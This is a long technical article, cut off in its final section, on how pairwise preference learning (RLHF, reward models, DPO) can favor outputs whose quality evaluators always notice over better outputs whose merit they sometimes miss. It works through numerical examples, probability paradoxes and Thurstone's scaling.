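# Why pairwise preference learning favors quality that evaluators always notice over excellence they sometimes miss

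## How comparisons between two outputs train a language model

Pairwise preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments of which of two outputs is better. Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, and then usually on example answers that people have written. Much of what they want beyond that, such as clear explanations or a kind tone, is hard to put into a rule. Most people can still compare two outputs and pick the better one, so preference learning uses those choices as a training signal.

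The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People chose the better of two video clips, each a second or two long, and about 900 of these choices trained a simulated robot to do backflips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought the method to pretrained language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

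So the method gives evaluators more of what they choose. But a pairwise comparison records which output won, not by how much, so an output whose merit everyone sees may win more comparisons than a better one whose merit some evaluators miss. Whether training then favors the worse output depends on how each step between the evaluator's choice and the finished model uses these results.

### From a choice to a score

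In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a toy example with two outputs. One is the single word "Paris". The other adds that the city has been France's capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The evaluator (the person or model that judges outputs) picks the longer answer, and the developers store the prompt, the winner and the loser. The next stage usually receives nothing else about the judgment, such as the evaluator's reasons or whether the choice was close.

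In practice, the number of outputs evaluators see at once varies. Ziegler's evaluators picked the best of four, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs to the same prompt. Ranking four outputs yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The rankings covered some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contains a fair amount of disagreement.

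To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about where choices come from. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers output $A$ to output $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

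The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that $A$ wins 73% of the time, two points 88%, three points 95%. Chess players will recognize the idea from Elo ratings, and Christiano and colleagues draw the same analogy. Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every output changes nothing, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. (That a higher win rate means a bigger benefit, and not just a more obvious one, is an assumption too.)

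The scores come from a reward model: a model trained on feedback to give each output a single score. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, swapping the last layer for one that returns a number. They then fit it to the stored comparisons by minimizing the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data set. For a single comparison the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the choice the evaluator actually made. Suppose the reward model already puts the longer Paris answer two points ahead. The loss is then 0.13. With the two answers level it is 0.69, and with the longer one two points behind it is 2.13. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in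 proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong choice (0.12 in the first case, 0.88 in the last). Comparisons that the reward model already predicts well therefore move it very little.

Now suppose many evaluators see the same two answers and three in four choose the longer one. Each choice of the longer answer pushes the gap up, and each choice of the shorter one pushes it down. The pushes balance where $\sigma$ of the gap equals three quarters, which puts the gap at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 points. With just two outputs, the fitted gap is the win rate on another scale. But real data sets typically hold one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, so the reward model has to infer how often an output would win from choices about other, similar outputs. It does this about as well as the noise permits. In a test by Ouyang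 and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of evaluators who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of evaluators who had not.

### From a score to a language model

The last stage is policy optimization ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. Evaluators take no part in this stage, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. A reward model is useful here because it can score far more outputs than people could read.

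Maximizing the score alone would go badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution would then be a model that puts all its probability on the one output with the highest reward, and that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A real reward model is also trustworthy only for outputs somewhat like those in its training data. Ziegler and colleagues therefore penalized the language model for drifting away from where it started, and this became standard. The objective is expected reward minus a weight times the KL divergence from the starting model:

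$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under training, $\pi_0$ the starting model, and $\beta$ the weight.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each output drawn from the new model, we take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to produce it than the starting model was. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws, and it is zero if the two models are identical. If the starting model gave the longer Paris answer half the time and the new model always gives it, the divergence is 0.69. If the starting model gave that answer once in a hundred times, the divergence is 4.6. The penalty is therefore largest when training makes a very rare output common.

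This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Each output's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

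The Paris example shows how much the weight $\beta$ matters. Suppose the two answers are the only possible ones, the starting model gives the longer one 20% of the time, and the reward gap is 1.10 points, as above. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the longer answer triple, and its share rises to 43%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds grow ninefold and the share is 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share exceeds 99.9%. The evaluators split three to one in every case, yet the last model almost never gives the answer that a quarter of them preferred. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability, and errors that looked minor in the reward model grow. Actual training only approximates the exact solution, but it shifts probability in the same direction.

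### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the observation that one can read the exact solution backward. Solve it for the reward, and

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every output the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains goes straight into the logistic loss:

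$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, it uses the output's probability under the language model relative to its probability under the starting model. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't generate new outputs during training, so it takes much less compute than PPO.

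DPO has the same target as the longer route through a reward model if evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the starting model gives every output some probability, and the language model is flexible enough to represent the exact solution. With limited data and limited models, the two routes can produce different results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, conclude that an explicit reward model can work better when data are scarce or the assumptions don't hold. But DPO does not obviously help with merit that some evaluators miss, because it fits the same record of wins with the same formula.

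### Order without amount

That record is ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, such as "the longer answer is better than the shorter one". Cardinal feedback also shows how much better, on a scale whose differences developers can compare and add. Whitfill and Slocum use willingness to pay as their example. If an evaluator would pay five dollars for one improvement and one dollar for another, developers learn that the evaluator values the first five times as much as the second.

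An ordinary rating from 1 to 5 reliably gives only the order of outputs. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a 1 is not one fifth as good as a 5. Developers also don't always keep the detail they collect about how strongly evaluators prefer one output. Evaluators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from one output being far better to the other being far better. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only those two labels.

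Comparisons carry less information than scores, but people are better at giving them, which is the main reason to use them. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked for absolute scores. Comparisons also don't require evaluators to share a scale. One evaluator may give a 4 to an output that another gives a 3, yet both can say which of two outputs they prefer.

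Early tests suggested that little is lost by training on comparisons instead of scores. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on comparisons and others on the true scores. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. But in these tests a program stood in for the evaluator and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so it never overlooked anything. The results are good evidence that comparisons suffice when evaluators notice all of the quality in what they judge, but they don't show what happens when evaluators miss some of it.

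### Where comparisons remain in use

For mathematics and code, developers can often have a program check the answer and use the result as the reward. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because no program can check tone, helpfulness or style. Developers still use comparisons for those qualities, though rarely in the single pass described above. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. It also describes pairwise comparison as simple but liable to "hide intensity of preference".

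Models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Some developers have a language model choose between outputs, at far lower cost, and others use an existing reward model, as *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, does for its RLHF stage. The judging models are often still trained on human choices. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a judge on people's pairwise preferences about how AI agents handle private information, then uses it to compare pairs of outputs during training. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise data to train a judge that scores outputs one at a time, so a system that uses individual scores can still depend on pairwise comparisons.

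Comparisons are also a common way to test the finished model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges and a group of non-experts compared a trained model with its predecessor without knowing which was which. The majority of the non-experts favored the trained model in 50.7% of cases and its predecessor in 8.7%. Arena, which ranks models by votes between pairs of outputs, also sells comparison tests to companies. By Lambert's account, its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell them.

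## Excellence that is noticed only sometimes: the claim stated exactly

Suppose a student asks for a proof of a theorem, and a language model can write three outputs. The first has a gap in it and is worth 0. The second is the textbook argument with every step written out. It is worth 1, and any evaluator can see that it works. The third is six lines long, takes an unexpected route, and makes clear why the theorem holds. It is worth 3, but one of its steps looks like a gap to evaluators who don't know a certain lemma, so they cannot distinguish this proof from the flawed one.

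These are the flawed, competent and excellent outputs. The recognition probability, $p$, is the chance that an evaluator notices what makes the excellent output good. The worths are invented numbers for how much each output benefits the person who asked, with the flawed output set to zero. On this scale, the excellent output is three times as beneficial as the competent one.

### Premises and conclusion

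The claim that comparisons favor the competent output has five premises:

1. An evaluator picks whichever of two outputs looks better.
2. The competent output always looks worth 1.
3. The excellent output looks worth 3 with probability $p$, and otherwise looks worth 0.
4. The recognition probability is below one half.
5. Developers keep only the winner of each comparison, and training favors the output that wins more often.

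It follows that training favors the competent output over one that is worth three times as much.

The arithmetic is short. The excellent output beats the competent one exactly when the evaluator notices its merit, so its head-to-head win rate (how often evaluators prefer it to that particular rival) is

$$P(\text{excellent} \succ \text{competent}) = p.$$

With $p = 0.4$, the excellent output loses six comparisons in ten. If these two outputs are the only ones in the data, the Bradley–Terry model scores the excellent one $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points, below the other. A weak KL penalty magnifies this gap. If a language model starts out writing each output half the time and is trained to the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$, it ends up writing the excellent output 1.7% of the time. The average value of its outputs falls by nearly half, from 2 to 1.03, while its win rate rises.

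With more than two outputs in the data, an output's score also depends on how it does against all the others, so the fifth premise needs more care there.

If the excellent output were worth 300 instead of 3, evaluators who notice its merit would still pick it, and those who miss the merit would still see a flawed proof. Every comparison would come out the same, so the data set and the trained model would not change. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the same insensitivity to magnitude across prompts. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other is better by 0.2 on each of two further prompts, so it wins two comparisons to one. Evaluators in that example overlook nothing, yet the count of wins favors the wrong model. In the proof example, the count favors the wrong output even on a single prompt, because the more valuable output wins less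 often.

### Overlooked value and divided taste

So far the excellent output has been worth 3 whether or not anyone notices its excellence. This assumption fits a proof, which stays correct even when an evaluator doesn't follow it, better than it fits a difficult poem. Perhaps 40% of readers get a great deal from the poem and the rest get nothing, and it isn't obvious that the rest are missing anything. The poem is then worth 3 to a share $p$ of people and 0 to everyone else, so its average worth is $3p$.

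If the evaluators are a fair sample of the readers, the poem and the proof each win against a competent rival with probability $p$, so they produce the same comparisons even though the right answer is different for each.

| $p$ | Wins against the competent output | Worth if evaluators overlook the merit | Average worth if tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3 | 1.2 |
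| 0.6 | 60% | 3 | 1.8 |

The competent output is worth 1 throughout. The majority is wrong about the proof at every $p$ below one half, but wrong about the poem only when $p$ is between one third and one half. Below one third, the comparisons give the correct result because the average reader is better off with the competent poem. In general, if an output is worth $v$ to those who like it, the majority is wrong when $p$ is between $1/v$ and $1/2$. That range is empty unless $v$ is more than 2, so divided taste causes the problem only when the people who like the output value it more than twice as much as the competent one.

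The error also lowers the average worth of the model's poems much less than that of its proofs. In the training calculation above, with $p = 0.4$, the average falls from 1.1 to about 1.0 for the poems and from 2 to 1.03 for the proofs.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat both cases with one formalism. They write the utility of an output $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context: anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model does not receive. For the poem, $z$ is the identity of the reader. For the proof, it is whether the evaluator spotted the merit. The data contain only the average over $z$ of who won:

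$$P(a \succ b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\big],$$

with a tie counting as half a win. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't, and this is the step at which the size of the difference disappears.

Their main example involves customers with different preferences. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. High-income students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about it. If 80% of the customers are high-income, responses that mention the grant lose four out of five comparisons. The assistant learns to leave it out, although including it would do more good on average.

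Siththaranjan and colleagues use expected utility, the average of $u(a,z)$ over the hidden context, as their benchmark. This is the natural target for the poem and the Pell Grant. But it undervalues the excellent proof, at least if $u$ records how good the output looks to the evaluator, because the average impression of that proof is $3p$ and its true worth is 3. With $p = 0.2$, even a method that recovered the average impression perfectly would rank the textbook argument first. Averaging judgments properly is therefore enough for a developer who believes that tastes differ, but one who believes that evaluators overlook value has to correct their judgments.

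Averaging can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues caution could be dangerous. An output worth 300 to one reader in a hundred and nothing to the others has an average worth of 3, the same as an output worth 3 to everyone, but many developers would not want to treat the two alike.

A more basic objection concerns the word "worth". Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a model that respects both the preferences in comparison data and how common the different outputs are. On that view, developers should maximize win rate, and a model that writes the competent output has simply done better. But the proof is about what one can justify from the comparisons, while the claim here is about a value they leave out. Someone who thinks an output's goodness is just a matter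 of people choosing it will see no error in either case. That position is defensible for poems but much harder to hold for mathematical proofs, or for advice whose results show up later whether or not the evaluator liked it.

### How missed excellence looks

The third premise, that an excellent output ranks below a competent one when the evaluator misses its merit, matters more than it may seem to. Suppose instead that the evaluator sees such an output as merely competent.

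Code gives an easy example. Two programs pass all the tests, and one of them is much easier to change later. An evaluator who only runs the tests sees no difference. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes this situation: people who judge only whether a response is factually or functionally correct may miss traits such as readability, which separate an excellent response from a merely correct one. When evaluators miss the merit, the two programs tie. If ties split evenly, the better program wins

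$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

of its comparisons. This is never below one half, so the effect vanishes. The signal can be weak. With $p = 0.1$ the better program wins only 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20 points. But it points the right way, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would still raise that program's share from 50% to 88%.

An unwelcome diagnosis can look worse than a competent answer to a reader who misses its value. A developer asks how to stop a program from crashing. The competent output adds a check that prevents this particular crash. The excellent output explains that the program crashes because two parts of it overwrite each other's data, and that the storage layer needs a redesign. A reader who recognizes the problem will be grateful, but one who doesn't will think the output ignored the question and proposed a month of work.

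Between a tie and a certain loss lies a range of cases. Let $t$ be the chance that an evaluator who misses the merit picks the excellent output anyway. Its win rate is then $p + (1-p)t$, which falls below one half when

$$t < \frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.4$, the excellent output loses most comparisons only if evaluators who overlook its merit choose it less than 17% of the time, which means it must look clearly bad to them. The threshold rises to 33% with $p = 0.25$ and 44% with $p = 0.1$, so the more rarely evaluators recognize excellence, the less the others have to dislike it. If only one evaluator in ten sees the point of an unusual answer, a mild dislike of its form among the other nine is enough. The claim therefore requires only that excellence look worse than competence, on balance, to the people who miss it, even if it doesn't look like outright failure, as it does in the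 proof example. How often that happens in practice depends on the evaluators and can't be determined by algebra.

### Noise, bias and disagreement

Preference data have several better-known faults, and some of them look like this one from a distance.

Random error is the most familiar kind of evaluator mistake, and collecting more judgments corrects it. If every evaluator recognizes the excellent output but clicks the wrong button one time in five, that output still wins 80% of comparisons, and a majority vote of five evaluators picks it 94% of the time. More judgments make the result worse when most evaluators miss the excellence. If each of the five has an independent 40% chance of noticing the merit and otherwise votes for the other output, the majority picks the excellent one only 32% of the time, and adding voters pushes that figure toward zero.

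Errors in judging quality can be as harmless as slips of the hand. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations from an output's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, then, under a mild technical condition, the learned scores rank outputs by average utility. Suppose an evaluator's impression of each output is off by a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2. The excellent output, two units ahead, then wins 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, it wins 56%. Such noise moves the win rate toward one half but never past it. The proof example violates the condition that errors follow the same distribution for every output. Evaluators make no error about the competent output, and when they misjudge the excellent one, they always underrate it by the full 3 units.

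Evaluators biased toward length or flattery make the opposite error, since they notice something of little worth and reward it. Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based metrics favored longer, more polished or more sycophantic replies that still contained factual errors. In the proof example, the competent output gains nothing this way, because it is worth 1 and evaluators value it at 1. If developers matched the two proofs for length and tone, the win rate would still be $p$.

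Evidence that evaluators have good taste therefore doesn't rule the effect out. Prolific, a company that supplies human feedback data, separates wins that came from being more effective from wins that came from length or flattery. In its data, substance beat surface by about 2.5 to 1 and length was not rewarded, although sycophancy still was when everyone's preferences were pooled. These results are encouraging about bias, but an answer can win by being more effective only if evaluators can see that it is. Evaluators who reward only visible substance would still pass over the six-line proof.

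The two faults can occur together. A user who dislikes hearing that the program needs a redesign may be less likely to recognize that the diagnosis is right, so a taste for flattery can lower $p$.

Plain disagreement is a different case. Suppose 60% of people want recipes in grams, 40% want them in cups, and everyone gains equally from getting their preferred unit. Training that follows the majority disappoints the other 40%, but it picks the option with the higher average benefit. The difficult poem also divides people by taste, but the minority has more at stake, so the majority's choice is the worse one. With the proof, there may be no conflict of taste. Evaluators who rejected it might change their minds once someone explained the missing lemma, whereas no similar explanation would make a reader enjoy the poem. A developer could therefore try to separate overlooked value from divided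 taste by explaining the merit and asking again. This test is imperfect because a convincing explanation can also persuade people to prefer a bad output.

### Older versions of the paradox

A standard observation in probability is that one quantity can exceed another most of the time and still have the lower average. The statistician Colin Blyth gave a small example in a talk in November 1972, and Cherry's *Apple Pie Paradox* retells it with the flavors switched. A diner scores each slice of pie from 1 to 6. Apple pie always scores 3. Cherry pie scores 2 with probability 0.56, and 4 or 6 with probability 0.22 each. Apple is the more enjoyable choice 56% of the time, but it averages 3.00 while cherry averages 3.32. Apple pie corresponds to the competent output, and cherry pie to an excellent one with a recognition probability of 0.44.

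Blyth's example includes a third pie, blueberry, which scores 1 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. It loses to both apple and cherry in head-to-head comparisons, and its average of 2.96 is the lowest. But when all three are compared at once, blueberry is the most likely to score highest, at 38%, followed by cherry at 33% and apple at 29%. This reverses the head-to-head order, although each pie's score distribution is fixed, and neither order matches the averages. The difference matters for data collection because some developers ask evaluators to pick the best of several outputs, while others show them two.

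Counting wins can favor the less reliable option. Ghosh and Nanda (2021), in *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables*, compare a guaranteed 999 points with a gamble that pays 1,000 points with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The gamble wins 60% of the time, but only by one point, and it averages 600. Similarly, an output that is usually slightly better than the competent one but occasionally disastrous would win most of its comparisons. Pairwise comparison ignores margins, which helps the competent output only when the excellent one wins less than half the time.

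Ghosh and Nanda explain that the right criterion depends on what the winner receives. One should choose the option that wins more often if every win brings the same prize, whatever its margin, but the option with the higher average if two players repeat the gamble many times and add up their points. A language model that answers millions of questions is much closer to the second game, because its users keep the benefit of each answer.

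In a short 1959 note, Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed that there are independent random quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ such that $X$ usually exceeds $Y$, $Y$ usually exceeds $Z$, and $Z$ usually exceeds $X$. All three of these probabilities can approach 61.8%. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2013) identifies the note as the first appearance of the idea. According to *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018), Steinhaus and Trybuła had steel bars in mind, where tests of randomly chosen bars could find type A stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A.

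Butler and Pogrebna also retell a 2018 investment example from Butler and Blavatskyy. Portfolio A pays \$4 million with probability 2/3 and \$1 million otherwise. Portfolio B always pays \$3 million. Portfolio C pays \$5 million with probability 1/3 and \$2 million otherwise. All three average \$3 million, but A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A five times in nine. If every payment from A were \$100,000 smaller, A would still beat B two times in three, despite having a lower average. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of $\mathbb{Z}^d$* (2026) constructs another such cycle from geometry, again with equal averages and winning probabilities just above one half.

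No set of single scores can agree with a cycle of this kind. The running example has no cycle. When $p$ is below one half, the competent output beats both the excellent one and the flawed one, and the excellent one beats the flawed one. A reward model can represent that order, so developers would see no sign in the data that something had gone wrong.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether it is reasonable to prefer the probable winner. According to Butler and Pogrebna, John Pratt argued in 1972 that such preferences are unreasonable, and Blyth defended them. Butler and Pogrebna agree with Blyth, and give the example of a fund manager who pays a bonus for picking the portfolio that outperforms the others by any margin.

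The evaluators in the running example don't need to have any such preference. Each picks the output that looks better, and the rule arises only when developers count the choices. People who can see the amounts at stake often choose differently. Butler and Pogrebna had 100 students choose between pairs of lotteries modeled on the paradox. In one set of three lotteries, the most common pattern was a cycle in which students chose against the probable winner in every pair. For example, many took a sure £10 over a lottery that paid £15 two times in three and £3 otherwise. Unlike the student who asked for a proof, a company whose sales depend on its rank in pairwise votes has the same incentive as the fund manager with the bonus, so the competent output may be the better one for that company to train for.

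## When agreement among evaluators is read as size of benefit

The scores of a reward model put outputs in order and also set distances between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these distances depend only on how often evaluators agree. Solving the formula for the gap between two scores gives

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{P(A\succ B\mid x)}{1-P(A\succ B\mid x)}.$$

| Evaluators who prefer $A$ | Lead of $A$ in points |
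|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

The premise behind this conversion, that evaluators agree more when the benefit is larger, fails when some merits are much easier to see than others. Suppose a language model answers questions about databases. One edit, worth 0.1, removes a typo from an answer, and evaluators prefer the clean version 99% of the time. Another edit, worth 2, replaces a query with one that will still run quickly when the table has grown a thousandfold. Only one evaluator in five notices this benefit. The others see two queries with the same result and pick at random, so the better query wins 60% of the time. Fixing the typo is worth a twentieth as much as improving the query, but the conversion gives it a gap eleven times as large.

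Both gaps have the right sign here, unlike the gap for the six-line proof, but a reward model can still rank answers wrongly when the two merits compete. Suppose one answer has the better query and a typo, and another has the ordinary query and no typo. A reward model that adds up what it learned from the separate edits scores the first answer 4.19 points lower, though it is worth 1.9 more. The score difference also predicts evaluators' choices poorly. It implies that the answer with the better query wins 1.5% of these comparisons, but the evaluators in the example would pick it 21% of the time, because those who understand the query don't mind the typo.

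The Bradley–Terry model can misjudge the size of an improvement even when evaluators notice everything. Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons that almost everyone would decide the same way. In the first, the outputs are identical except for an obvious spelling error in the loser. In the second, the winner gives accurate health information and the loser gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Because the choice frequencies are nearly the same, the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Once nearly everyone agrees, a larger benefit can't raise agreement much further. Medical errors are also often harder to spot than spelling errors. If evaluators chose the accurate advice only 80% of the time, its score would be 1.39 points higher than that of the dangerous advice, less than a third of the gap produced by correcting the typo.

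When agreement is close to 100%, a few stray votes can change the score a lot. Moving from 50% to 51% agreement adds 0.04 points, but moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A spelling correction earns 4.6 points if one evaluator in a hundred picks the misspelled version, perhaps by accident, and 6.9 if only one in a thousand does. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, conclude from a similar calculation that developers should compare outputs that are fairly close in value.

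But Sun and colleagues also think a reward model only has to put outputs in the correct order, not get the distances between them right, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which output comes first. That is true when developers use the reward model to pick the best of several finished outputs to one prompt, but with a KL penalty, the exact solution to training depends on the scores themselves. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that writes each version half the time, training raises the share of clean spelling to 99% and the share of better queries to 60%. Measured by KL divergence, the spelling correction moves the model about 32 times as far as the query does. A small $\beta$ brings both shares close to 100%, but then, whenever two merits compete within one answer, the model almost always favors the one with the larger gap.

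### When larger benefits do produce more agreement

The premise has a respectable derivation, and Sun and colleagues spell out what it requires. Each output has one fixed value, the same for everyone. An evaluator's impression is this value plus a personal bias $b$, and the evaluator picks the output that makes the better impression. So $A$ wins when its true lead exceeds the difference between the biases:

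$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=P\big(b_B-b_A<r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big).$$

If the difference in biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt, pair of outputs and evaluator, the probability that an evaluator prefers the better output is exactly $\sigma$ of its true lead. Converting preference frequencies back into gaps then recovers that lead. When the lead is small, an evaluator prefers the better output only if the biases nearly cancel or favor it, but when the lead is large, the evaluator prefers it under almost any biases.

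*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) builds on this link to argue that ordinary preference training implicitly captures preference strength. With enough comparisons, training fits each score gap to the true win rate, which on this account reflects the size of the difference. Neural networks also tend to give similar scores to similar outputs, so a reward model can apply what it learned from one comparison to others. Kaufmann and colleagues also reason that RLHF would probably not work as well as it does if the learned gaps were arbitrary.

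In simulations that support this argument, Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices from known utilities, fitted a plain Bradley–Terry model, and measured how well the sizes of the fitted gaps correlated with those of the true gaps. The correlation was clearly above zero across the simulated data sets, including one in which the evaluators never made a mistake. Every difference in that data set produces the same certain choice, so the network must have learned the sizes from how the outputs' features relate to one another. But all the simulated evaluators responded to the full difference in utility, and none overlooked a particular merit, so the simulations don't cover cases like the database query. The researchers describe the preference strength learned this way as indirect and possibly weak or noisy, and their method adds other signals of strength, such as how far evaluators agree.

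Real judgments also support the premise that larger differences produce more agreement. In HelpSteer3, Nvidia's set of human comparisons, annotators grade the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set one annotator's judgment aside and, where all the others favored the same output, checked whether the missing judgment agreed with them. It did in 96.35% of 3,236 cases where the others' average preference was weak, and in all 3,929 cases where it was stronger. So when a difference looks larger to some people, others are more likely to agree with them. But the grades record only how large a difference looked, so the check can't be used to determine whether a difference that looked slight really was slight. Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay data support the premise less.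 A model trained on choices predicted the stated sums with more than twice the squared error of one trained on such sums, though training on sums would help with that task in any case.

Even if everyone shares one utility, a win rate reveals only how large a difference is relative to the noise. Khorasani and colleagues let the noise vary from prompt to prompt by dividing the gap by a scale $q(x)$:

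$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Doubling both the gap between two responses and the noise in evaluators' judgments leaves every choice probability unchanged. A 60% win rate can therefore come from a small difference on a clear question or a large difference on a confusing one.

### Thurstone's condition of equal spread

Psychologists faced a version of this problem early in the twentieth century, when Edward Thorndike and others built scales for judging handwriting and children's drawings. They assumed that if judges preferred specimen B to A as often as they preferred C to B, the two differences in quality were equal. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that this holds only when all the specimens are equally ambiguous.

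The underlying model comes from Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. The excellence that a judge perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defined the scale of excellence so that one judge's impressions of a specimen form a bell curve, and for practical purposes he assumed that a group's impressions do too. The curve has an average $S$ and a spread (standard deviation) $s$, which is large for specimens that are hard to judge. If the impressions of two specimens vary independently,

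$$S_A-S_B=z_{AB}\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2},$$

where $z_{AB}$ is the win rate converted into standard deviations: 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 2.33 for 99%. The same win rate means a larger difference when the specimens are more ambiguous.

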